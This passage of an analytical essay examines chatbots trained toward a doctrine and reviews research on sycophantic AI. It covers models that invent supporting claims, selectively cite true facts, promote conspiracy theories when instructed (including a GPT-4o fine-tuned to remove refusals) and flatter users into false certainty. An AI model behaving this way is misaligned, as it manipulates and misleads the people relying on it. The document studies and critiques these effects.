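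Indian developers built several Hindu chatbots, with names like GitaGPT, that used OpenAI's models and text from the Bhagavad Gita to answer in the voice of the god Krishna. The news site Rest of World tested some of them in 2023 and found answers that condoned killing when duty requires it. In the Gita, Krishna urges a reluctant warrior to fight, and commentators have debated for centuries what this means for everyone else. A chatbot that draws on the verses without the commentary can misrepresent the religion even when it is faithful to the text.

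Ansari, an open-source Muslim assistant that the engineer Waleed Kadous began in 2023, runs on a general-purpose model and searches the Quran, collections of the Prophet's sayings and legal reference works before it answers. For Fanar, a state-backed team at a research institute in Qatar trained one Arabic model from scratch and adapted another from Google's Gemma. The training was mainly for Arabic language and culture. Fanar handles religious questions with a separate retrieval system, which looks up scripture instead of relying on what the models learned in training.

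Most builders of religious chatbots have probably chosen retrieval because their users care about exact wording. Believers consider a misquoted verse a serious error, and a fine-tuned model can misquote fluently. Political groups have less reason to care about exact wording, since few of them have a fixed text.

### Left-wing and secular models

Researchers, not activists, built the best-documented left-wing models. Rozado made LeftWingGPT as a counterpart to RightWingGPT, then combined the two in DepolarizingGPT, a website that gives a left-wing, a right-wing and a conciliatory answer to each question. He fine-tuned these models to show how easily a model's politics can change, not to prove a doctrine true. Agiza et al. and Graham et al. also trained left-leaning models as experiments.

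Open Paws, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for animal advocates, is closer to a group training a model on its own values. It has released versions of Llama 3 further trained on material about animal advocacy. It says openly that the models are meant to help campaigners write and plan, and to counter what it sees as indifference to animals in ordinary models. There is little evidence of how the models behave when a user disagrees.

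An artists' collective founded the Synthetic Party in Denmark in 2022. The party was as much a work of art about people who don't vote as a political movement, and it didn't reach the ballot. Its leader was a chatbot, Leader Lars, whose policies came from the publications of small Danish parties that had failed to win seats. These policies included a universal basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than twice the average salary.

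The shortage of left-wing cases may reflect lower demand, since ChatGPT already leaned left in Rozado's tests and progressive users have had less reason to build an alternative. Journalists may also be more likely to cover a chatbot that denies climate change than one that promotes a plant-based diet. We therefore can't infer from the known cases how doctrine models divide between left and right.

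### How the cases compare

The table separates models known to have been trained towards a body of beliefs from those that mainly follow instructions or search a library.

| Model | Builder | How it acquired the doctrine | Known reach | Evidence about the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo-LLM and Enoch | Mike Adams | Fine-tuning | 734 downloads in one month from one site | Good for the method, weak for the data |
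| GPT-4chan | Yannic Kilcher | Fine-tuning | Over 30,000 posts | Good |
| Custom models on 4chan, 2023 | Anonymous users | Unclear, may include fine-tuning | Unknown | Weak |
| Arya | Gab | System prompt, other training unknown | Unknown | Good for the prompt only |
| GatGPT | Defense Distributed | Unknown | Unknown | Very weak |
| Xi Jinping Thought chatbot | Institute under China's internet regulator | Databases, possibly also training | Internal use when announced | Mostly official statements |
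| Magisterium AI | Longbeard | Retrieval | Public service, users in many countries | Fairly good |
| Kallm | Gloo | Unclear | Unknown | Mostly company statements |
| GitaGPT and similar | Indian developers | Prompts and scripture | Unknown | Fair |
| Ansari | Waleed Kadous | Retrieval | Unknown | Good, the code is public |
| LeftWingGPT | David Rozado | Fine-tuning | Research demonstration | Good |
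| Open Paws models | Open Paws | Further training of Llama 3 | Unknown | Fair |

Only Adams is known to have both trained a model towards his own beliefs and presented its agreement as a sign that they are true. This one well-documented case shows that such models exist, but not that they are common.

### How common private models are

All of these builders wanted an audience, or at least did not hide. Someone who trains a model for personal use, or for a prayer group or a small political circle, has no reason to announce it. At Tinker's current prices, a thousand such people could each train a small model for less than $2,000 combined, so cost no longer does much to limit how many people can do this.

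Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that models which never refuse a request have become more accessible and popular in recent months. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told its reporters that everybody can now run their own state-of-the-art model "for great things and terrible things". However, removing a model's refusals doesn't make it endorse a doctrine. Many people who download an unrestricted model probably want privacy, fiction or forbidden instructions, not confirmation of their politics.

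Searching public collections would find some doctrine models. *Assessing the system instruction vulnerabilities of large language models* searched OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customised versions of ChatGPT, for chatbots that seemed to give health disinformation. The same method could work for religious or political doctrines, but it would mostly find prompted chatbots, since the store's customisation tools don't retrain the model. Hugging Face is a better place to look for fine-tuned models, but a search by description would miss one named something like "my-llama-test-3", and testing every upload for its opinions would be a large job.

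Companies that sell hosted fine-tuning could better estimate how common these models are, because they hold the training files. A provider could take a random sample of customers' datasets, have a model sort them by purpose and publish the share that teach a religious, political or medical doctrine, without naming anyone. This would miss models trained on home graphics cards, which a secretive group would be most likely to use. For those, the only practical method may be an anonymous survey asking people whether they have trained a model on their own beliefs and what they use it for.

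## Why agreement from one's own model is weak evidence

Suppose a man fine-tunes a model on his own essays and then asks it whether his theory of inflation is right. The model agrees. How much more confident he should be depends on how likely it was to agree if he was wrong. An endorsement supports a claim only so far as it is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, expresses this in odds:

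odds after = odds before × P(agrees if true) ÷ P(agrees if false)

Suppose a candid adviser agrees with a model's owner 90% of the time when he is right and 30% of the time when he is wrong. If he starts out 50% confident, her agreement raises his confidence to 75%. His own model, trained to agree, does so 99% of the time when he is right and 98% of the time when he is wrong, so its agreement raises his confidence from 50% to only 50.25%. It would take about 108 independent endorsements from the model to equal one from the adviser.

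Now suppose he mistakes the model for the adviser, asks his question in five different wordings and counts the answers as independent. He triples his odds for each answer, reaches 243 to 1, and is 99.6% sure. Most of the error comes from mistaking the model for the adviser. With the right percentages for the model, five answers would take him only to 51.3%, even if they were independent.

These percentages are invented, and a real model's agreement may be slightly stronger evidence. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained held absurd claims less firmly than plausible ones, so their agreement probably still partly reflected what they had learned in pretraining. But a builder who wants a reliable doctrine model is trying to remove that influence, and the more he succeeds, the weaker the model's agreement is as evidence. Even if the doctrine is true and the model's answers are correct,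 they add almost nothing to any reasons he already had for believing it.

Disagreement is more informative. The model disagrees with its owner 1% of the time when he is right and 2% when he is wrong, so an objection should lower his confidence that he is right from 50% to 33%. But he is likely to treat the objection as a fault and train the model to stop making it. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, describe a commercial version of this problem. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, a company that wants its model to look reliable does best by sometimes telling them what they already believe. An owner who corrects only the answers he dislikes pushes his own model toward the same behavior.

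### Five answers from one source

Counting copies of one source as independent evidence is a mistake much older than chatbots. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953, section 265), Wittgenstein imagines someone who tries to check his memory of a train's departure time by picturing a page of the timetable. The picture comes from the same memory, and he has no way to test it. Wittgenstein compares him to a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it said was true. Justification, he writes, "consists in appealing to something independent". He was discussing the idea of a private language, one that only its user could understand (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Private Language*), but the point applies to evidence in general.

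Wittgenstein describes a man who checks his memory of a train time by picturing the timetable, and compares this to buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm what it says. Someone who consults a model trained on his own essays is closer to the man with the timetable, because he is checking his beliefs against a source he produced himself, whereas the newspaper was at least written by somebody else.

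Even with an ordinary model, getting the same answer repeatedly is weak evidence that the answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected by asking a model each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Consistency correlated with correctness for every model tested, but only weakly.

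Asking several companies' models is better, though by less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula estimates how many independent opinions a panel is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of opinions and r is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the same formula, those three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. More accurate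 models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

Five answers from one doctrine model should be more alike than that. At a correlation of 0.95, they would provide as much evidence as 1.04 independent answers. People don't seem to allow for this unprompted. In the experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a consensus from a single source as in one from independent sources.

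### Bubble or echo chamber

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses Wittgenstein's newspapers to explain what he calls bootstrapped corroboration, then adds a case closer to a doctrine model. Someone who believes that the Paleo diet is best chooses advisers he trusts because they believe it too. Even if each adviser reached that view independently, their agreement gives him little evidence for it, because he picked them for holding it. Nguyen says the believer should also discount their agreement on anything that follows from the shared belief. For a doctrine model, this includes conclusions that follow from the training data but don't appear in it.

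One objection to being this strict is that people who merely defer to others can add weight if they have good reasons for choosing whom to trust. Nguyen accepts this, following the philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey. Most scientists who accept climate change have not analysed the data themselves, but they have some ability to tell a competent climatologist from a crank. This defence seems unlikely to apply to a doctrine model, because its owner chose whom it should trust.

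Nguyen's main distinction is between two kinds of closed community, epistemic bubbles and echo chambers. In a bubble, other voices are missing, perhaps by accident, and hearing them can be enough to burst it. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust outsiders, so hearing them changes nothing or makes matters worse. In his toy example, a cult leader teaches that all outsiders are controlled by alien ghosts from Mars and will call the group's members lunatics. When they do, the prediction comes true and the members trust the leader more.

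A model that only recites a doctrine resembles a bubble. A chatbot that recites one church's catechism leaves out what other churches think, but it doesn't discourage its user from asking them. A model starts to work like an echo chamber when it is also trained to discredit outsiders. Agiza and colleagues did this on a small scale by marking advice to consult fact-checkers as the answer to avoid. Enoch seems closer to an echo chamber, because Adams's nonprofit promotes it as a correction to a pro-pharma bias in nearly all other models, which gives users a reason to dismiss any chatbot that contradicts it. Self-validating models probably tend to become echo chambers, because an owner who trusted outside sources would have less use for his own model's approval.

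A model may also be better than a book or a radio host at defending a user's belief, because it can explain away the particular objection that the user's doctor made that morning, whereas a book can only warn readers in general terms that doctors will object.

Adams is partly right about the other models. Their errors are correlated, so their agreement with each other is also weaker evidence than it seems, but that doesn't make his own model more likely to be right.

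### How a careful user becomes certain

One might expect a careful reasoner to be safe from all this. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model to check. Their user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are. She starts at even odds and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. Each round has four steps:

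1. She states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two relevant facts. Each points towards the truth with a probability of 60%.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic one makes whichever claim best supports what she just said, and invents it if necessary.
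4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

The chatbot is sycophantic in a fraction π of rounds, picked at random. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Each misleading claim multiplies her odds by 1.5 and each accurate one divides them by 1.5, so she reaches 99% once she has heard 12 more misleading claims than accurate ones.

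An impartial chatbot misled the user by chance in fewer than 1% of conversations. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and it reached half at π = 1. When the user voices an early doubt, the chatbot responds with a supporting claim, which makes her likelier to voice the doubt again, and the cycle repeats. This happens even though the chatbot has no view about vaccines and no plan to persuade her. A control chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of what she had said, misled fewer users at every level of π.

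A doctrine model would be simpler and worse. When π is 1, a sycophantic model moves about as many undecided users towards the truth as away from it, but a model that always supports an anti-vaccine doctrine pushes them all in the same direction. If each answer included one claim supporting the doctrine, and an undecided user believed the claim had been chosen impartially, 12 answers would raise her confidence in the doctrine from 50% to over 99%.

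Chandra and colleagues tested two remedies. The first restricts the chatbot to true facts but lets it choose which to report. Fewer users came to believe something false, but the rate still rose with π, because carefully selected truths can support a false belief. A doctrine model that cites only real studies could mislead people in the same way.

The second remedy is to tell the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She starts with no idea how sycophantic it is and infers this as she goes, along with the facts about vaccines. This helped much more than the first remedy, but for π between 0.1 and 0.5 she still went wrong significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5, she usually noticed the flattery and stopped listening. With both remedies together, she still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.2 upwards. For this informed user, the truthful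 sycophant was more dangerous than the one that made things up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than invention.

The remaining risk for an informed user is small, however. By Bayes' rule, a user whose suspicions cover the chatbot's real behaviour will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Warnings therefore work quite well for ideal reasoners. Chandra and colleagues mention that Allan Brooks and another user kept spiralling even after they came to suspect flattery, so warnings may help real people less.

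A second analysis is closer to the situation of someone who trains a model on their own writing. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers a chatbot that generates its examples as though the user's hypothesis were true. If 30 of 100 users favour a hypothesis beforehand, on average 30 will favour it after each exchange. The users learn nothing as a group, but each tends to become surer of the hypothesis they started with.

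In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied real chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A model in which person and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs substantially better than one in which the person is the main driver. Over time, the strongest influence was from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. Because everyone in the sample had already shown delusional thinking, we can't estimate from these logs how common such loops are. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) report a mathematical result that strong and authentic outside evidence can bring a trapped user back to the truth. That presumably requires the user to accept the evidence as authentic, which an echo chamber prevents.

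### When a group trains on its own output

A group can create a slower version of the same loop if its members use a chatbot's answers in new sermons or articles and then train the next version on those texts, as Natural News might with Enoch. When the new version repeats a claim more confidently, members take this as further evidence, although the model learned the claim from them. If the group's only real evidence justified odds of 3 to 1 (75%), counting it three times would give 27 to 1 (96%).

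Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out when this goes wrong. One AI system and N − 1 people are trying to estimate an unknown quantity, and the people keep making honest but imprecise measurements. They tell the AI what they believe, it combines their beliefs and reports the result, and each person treats the report as independent information. The group locks in a false belief if

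(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full. Below the threshold, the group finds the truth. Above it, the recycled opinions grow exponentially while the new measurements only accumulate steadily, so even an endless supply of good evidence arrives too slowly.

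With 100 people, the weight the model gives their beliefs and the weight they give its answers need only exceed 0.1 each to trap them in an echo chamber. A small group could also be trapped if the model trained directly on its members' writing. If the model gave their beliefs full weight and they gave its answers half weight, three members would be enough. A single user is harder to trap under Qiu and colleagues' formula, although they suggest that personalising models just shrinks the echo chamber to one user. Even if the model gave his beliefs full weight, he would have to trust it more than he trusts himself.

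The formula depends on nobody noticing where the AI's opinions come from. The evidence that such loops occur in practice is also fairly weak. Qiu and colleagues first ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary. On all four topics, the opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. But the simulated people had instructions about how much to trust the authority and received no new facts.

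They then looked at WildChat, a collection of real conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were, and whether the trend turned downwards when OpenAI updated its models. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates they could test. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed the most active individuals, the estimated effect was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two. They call the evidence preliminary, and a narrower range of ideas is different from a false belief.

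There seems to be no comparable study of a small group with its own model, where the feedback loop should be tighter. Such a group could test for the loop by keeping a dated archive and training one version of the model only on texts from before the group had a chatbot. If the newer version gives more confident answers than that one on points where the group has learned nothing new, the loop probably caused the extra confidence.

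### What a partisan adviser is good for

A doctrine model can still be useful, because its answer can be strong evidence of what the doctrine is even when it is weak evidence that the doctrine is true. Suppose a chatbot trained on Catholic teaching answers that a practice is wrong. If it would give that answer 95% of the time when the Church teaches this and 10% of the time when it doesn't, the answer raises the chance that the Church teaches it from 50% to about 90%. A student of religion, a journalist or a new convert may want to know what the Church teaches, though for fine points they would still need the original documents.

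A doctrine model can also offer arguments, and an owner who can check an argument need not trust the model that produced it. If the argument is that two of his essays contradict each other, he can reread them. He can also check a calculation or a reference. Omissions are harder to check, and Chandra and colleagues' truthful sycophant shows how much harm they can do. He could ask an ordinary model, or one trained on the opposite doctrine, for the best case against his view.

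The most natural use of a partisan model may be rehearsal. A campaigner can practise against a model of her opponents before a debate, and a believer can find out how his own side would answer a hard question. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports trials with 2,500 people in which openly partisan assistants improved users' judgement of information, especially when the assistant opposed the user's views. This supports practising against a partisan model, which is roughly the opposite of asking one's own model for approval.

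The best reply to the whole argument is that an owner knows how he trained his model and can discount its agreement, which is right in principle but requires him to estimate how often it agrees with him when he is wrong. If it agrees 99% of the time when he is right and 98% when he is wrong, then by Bayes' rule its agreement should barely change his confidence. He could estimate the second number by asking the model about claims in his own style that he knows to be false, and counting how many it accepts. This only works when the answer is already known, which is usually not the case for the claims he most wants confirmed.

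Unlike the owner, someone who comes across the model's answer in a posted transcript may not know who trained the model or on what, and so can't tell how much to discount the answer.

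## What agreeable models do to people's beliefs in experiments

A person who knows that a chatbot was trained to agree should give its agreement almost no weight. In experiments, people who talk to an agreeing chatbot often become more confident. This effect is largest in comparison with a chatbot that criticises them, and it shrinks or sometimes disappears in comparison with a neutral chatbot or no chatbot.

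### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied chatbots that take the user's side in personal conflicts. They first tested eleven leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which people described a dispute and other users voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models approved of the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

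In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined that they were the poster in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved of what they had done or, like the Reddit voters, disapproved. In a third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or a disapproving chatbot. The approving one took the user's side about as often as commercial chatbots do.

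After the live chats, people with the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes, perhaps because people had no memories of their own to weigh against the reply. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the approving one.

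Telling participants that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective, and Adams advertises a chatbot as objective by describing it as "trained on reality".

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral adviser. The 1.04-point gap is between approval and criticism, and the criticism may account for much of it. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval, so a neutral comparison is hard to create.

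### Agreement about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a version told to validate their views, one with a version told to question them, and one with a version given no instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

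Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These changes are small. On a 100-point scale, the validating chatbot would move a supporter of gun control from 80 to just below 83. GPT-4o without instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

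The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of flattery and information separately. Some of the validating and questioning chatbots supplied facts, and others only agreed or disagreed. The two types of chatbot pushed attitudes apart when they supplied facts, but their effects did not detectably differ when they supplied none. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

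This result suggests that a doctrine model could persuade people without being friendly, as long as it kept supplying claims that support the doctrine. Users may not care whether the claims are true, or may not be able to tell.

### Compared with a neutral chatbot or none

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral comparison and followed people for three weeks. The study randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, in which they described doing or considering something questionable, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

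People with the agreeing chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. Their certainty did not grow over the three weeks. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, participants who had one agreeing conversation about a conflict did not blame the other person more than those who had a neutral conversation. Criticism may therefore explain part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams asked different questions.

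The agreeing chatbot did affect people's relationships. Its users felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and they were slightly less satisfied with their social contacts than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They also became more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot, though they spent no less time with other people. The owner of a doctrine model could similarly take fewer questions to other people and so hear fewer objections, even if his certainty stayed the same.

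In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided on their own, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a more sycophantic one.

The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to drive people apart. Participants also became more confident in their decisions, which was partly justified because their answers became more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

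The likely explanation is that a biased chatbot still mentioned facts and objections that people had not considered. Decisions converged more when a larger share of the chatbot's arguments went against the user. That share was smaller for the more sycophantic chatbot, which left people's decisions about as far apart as if they had talked to nobody. A doctrine model that never gave the other side's arguments would probably also fail to bring people closer together, and it might drive them further apart.

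An experiment by Batista and Griffiths shows that an ordinary chatbot can do harm without giving political opinions. They asked 557 people to discover the hidden rule behind a series of numbers. An unmodified chatbot made people more confident and less likely to find the rule, about as much as one set up to confirm their guesses. To find such a rule, people need to see examples that don't fit their first guess, so a chatbot that keeps offering examples that do fit keeps them from noticing a mistake.

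The table compares the main results by what each agreeing chatbot was up against.

| Comparison | Experiment | People | Effect of the agreeing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproving chatbot | Cheng and colleagues, live chats | 800 | Felt 1.04 points more in the right, out of 7 |
| Chat about pets | Rathje and colleagues | 3,285 in three experiments | Attitudes 2.68 points more extreme, certainty up 4.04 points |
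| Neutral chatbot | Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | 1,364 in four groups | No significant difference in certainty |
| No chatbot | Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,500 | Ordinary chatbot brought opposing sides closer; more sycophantic one made no significant difference |

### Whether people want agreement

Most people like a chatbot that agrees with them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to want to use the same chatbot again. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabeled, then choose one to continue with. The agreeing chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, mostly because people felt it understood them best. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

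However, there seems to be a limit to how much agreement people want from a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Ordinary chatbots may already agree about as much as most people want. This limit may not apply to doctrine models, because a model can consistently endorse its owner's beliefs without praising the owner.

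People also have trouble seeing agreement as bias. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased. Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants called chatbots that had merely echoed them "objective" or "fair". An owner will therefore probably misjudge whether his model is biased, and he may see an ordinary model that corrects him as biased.

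### Chatbots that take a political side

Unlike an agreeing chatbot, which adapts to the user's views, a doctrine model has a fixed position. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) studied how a fixed slant affects the questions people ask. Their 223 participants used a chatbot to research universal healthcare, student debt or federal funding for cities that limit cooperation with immigration enforcement. Some used a neutral version based on GPT-4. Others used a version that favoured or opposed their existing view. Its instructions were slanted, and the library it searched excluded the other side's articles.

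The researchers classified each search by whether the person was looking for support for their existing view or for the opposite view. With a neutral chatbot, the share of supportive searches exceeded the share of opposing ones by 16 percentage points. With a chatbot that shared the person's view, the gap was 43 points. A chatbot that opposed the person's view did not make searches significantly more balanced than the neutral one did.

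People noticed when a chatbot opposed their view, but they didn't rate the one that shared it as significantly more biased than the neutral one. In pilot tests, a much stronger slant put people off because the chatbot gave opinions instead of answering their questions. A doctrine model that answers practical questions competently may therefore hold its users' attention better than one that preaches.

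One-sided questions can add to the effect of one-sided answers. Adams's leading question about climate change is an extreme example. But one-sided searching doesn't necessarily change what people believe. In an earlier experiment by Sharma and colleagues with 115 people, neutral chatbots led to more one-sided searching than an ordinary search engine, but opinions on the topics hardly changed.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, found changes in opinion. They gave GPT-3.5, now a very old model, hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral, then had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats each talk to one of the three versions. In one task, participants learned about obscure issues such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to end. In another, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety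 and services for veterans.

Many participants moved towards the chatbot's position even when it went against their party. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

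Participants whose chatbot shared their politics are the most like the owner of a doctrine model, and their results were mixed. Republicans who discussed a conservative proposal with the conservative chatbot did not become significantly more supportive than those who used the neutral one, probably because they already agreed with the proposal. Their budgets left more room for change and did shift significantly. The largest average changes in the budget task were among people whose chatbot opposed their politics, although Fisher and colleagues write that people moved even further with a chatbot on their own side.

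Slightly more than half of the people with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and it seemed to influence them as much as it influenced those who didn't recognise it. The sample was too small to rule out that noticing the bias helped a little. People who said they knew more about AI than average were somewhat less affected, though the evidence for this was also weak.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

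Thomas Costello and others reported in 2024 that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that tested whether such conversations can also increase belief. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again.

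The first experiment used a copy of GPT-4o that researchers fine-tuned to remove almost all of its refusals. The second used the standard model, and the third added an instruction to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The last experiment used newer models with their usual safeguards but allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief and how often an AI fact-checker judged that the chatbot had made false claims when promoting a theory.

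| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to argue against it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, refusals removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The researchers told a fifth model, GPT-5.2, to increase people's belief in their theories, but it mostly refused and argued against the theories instead. People believed their theory 14.0 points less after talking to it.

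In the first two experiments, promotion and correction changed average belief by about the same amount, but correction produced large changes more often. With the first model, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory when the chatbot argued against it, while 7% moved that far towards it when the chatbot argued in favour. But one participant who was 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour was 99% sure after talking to the standard GPT-4o.

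People also liked the chatbot that misled them. They thought it made stronger arguments and gave them more new information than the chatbot that argued against the theory, and they rated the two about equally unbiased.

### What decides the direction

The direction of belief change in these experiments depended mostly on the chatbot's goal and the facts it supplied. This fits the results of Rathje and colleagues, whose chatbots changed attitudes only when they offered facts. People can't easily check many claims during a conversation, so false ones can persuade as well as true ones. Costello and colleagues counted about 12 checkable claims per conversation that bore directly on the theory being discussed.

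When the instructions required accuracy, the model was still more effective at correcting belief in the theory than at promoting it. Part of the reason is that it failed to promote the theory in 15% of conversations, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than before, but it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Among standard GPT-4o's conversations, even the quarter with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points on average.

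This fits the formal models of false certainty, in which a selection of true claims could also mislead. If the GPT-4o results carry over, a doctrine model trained only on accurate claims would be less persuasive than one that invents evidence, but a quick search would not show its claims to be false.

How far beliefs move also depends on the user. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in either direction, and that frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Conlon and Schwardmann found that regular users made better use of a sycophantic chatbot's advice, in that it brought their decisions closer together. Experience therefore seems to offer some protection. Owners of doctrine models may have plenty of experience but also unusual trust in one model, and neither experiment tested that combination. Political views and religiousness did not reliably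 predict who would be persuaded.

Corrections worked well in Costello and colleagues' experiments. After the first model had promoted a theory, participants had a second conversation, which disclosed the deception and rebutted the model's false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The person worried about chemicals from aircraft ended at 10%. But the correction came immediately, from researchers who admitted the deception. A doctrine model's builder has no reason to arrange a correction, and may have trained the model to explain why critics can't be trusted.

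Belief also spread less easily in public than in private. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. When the model argued against a theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the model argued for it, that share rose by at most 8.8 points, an increase that could have been due to chance. People may worry about their reputation when they post something doubtful. They may worry less in a group that shares the belief, where a post supporting it could earn approval.

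### Delusions in case reports

The most alarming evidence comes from individual cases rather than experiments. Allan Brooks, the recruiter whose mathematical theory GPT-4o praised, believed it for weeks and acted on it. Ethics committees would not let researchers deliberately try to produce that outcome. Cases like his show that a chatbot can sustain a false belief for much longer than an experiment lasts. Researchers can also read the full exchange to see how the belief developed.

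News reports can't show how common this is, because journalists report the dramatic cases and nobody counts the people who had similar conversations and lost interest. The chat logs of Mehta and colleagues and the formal models can't show it either.

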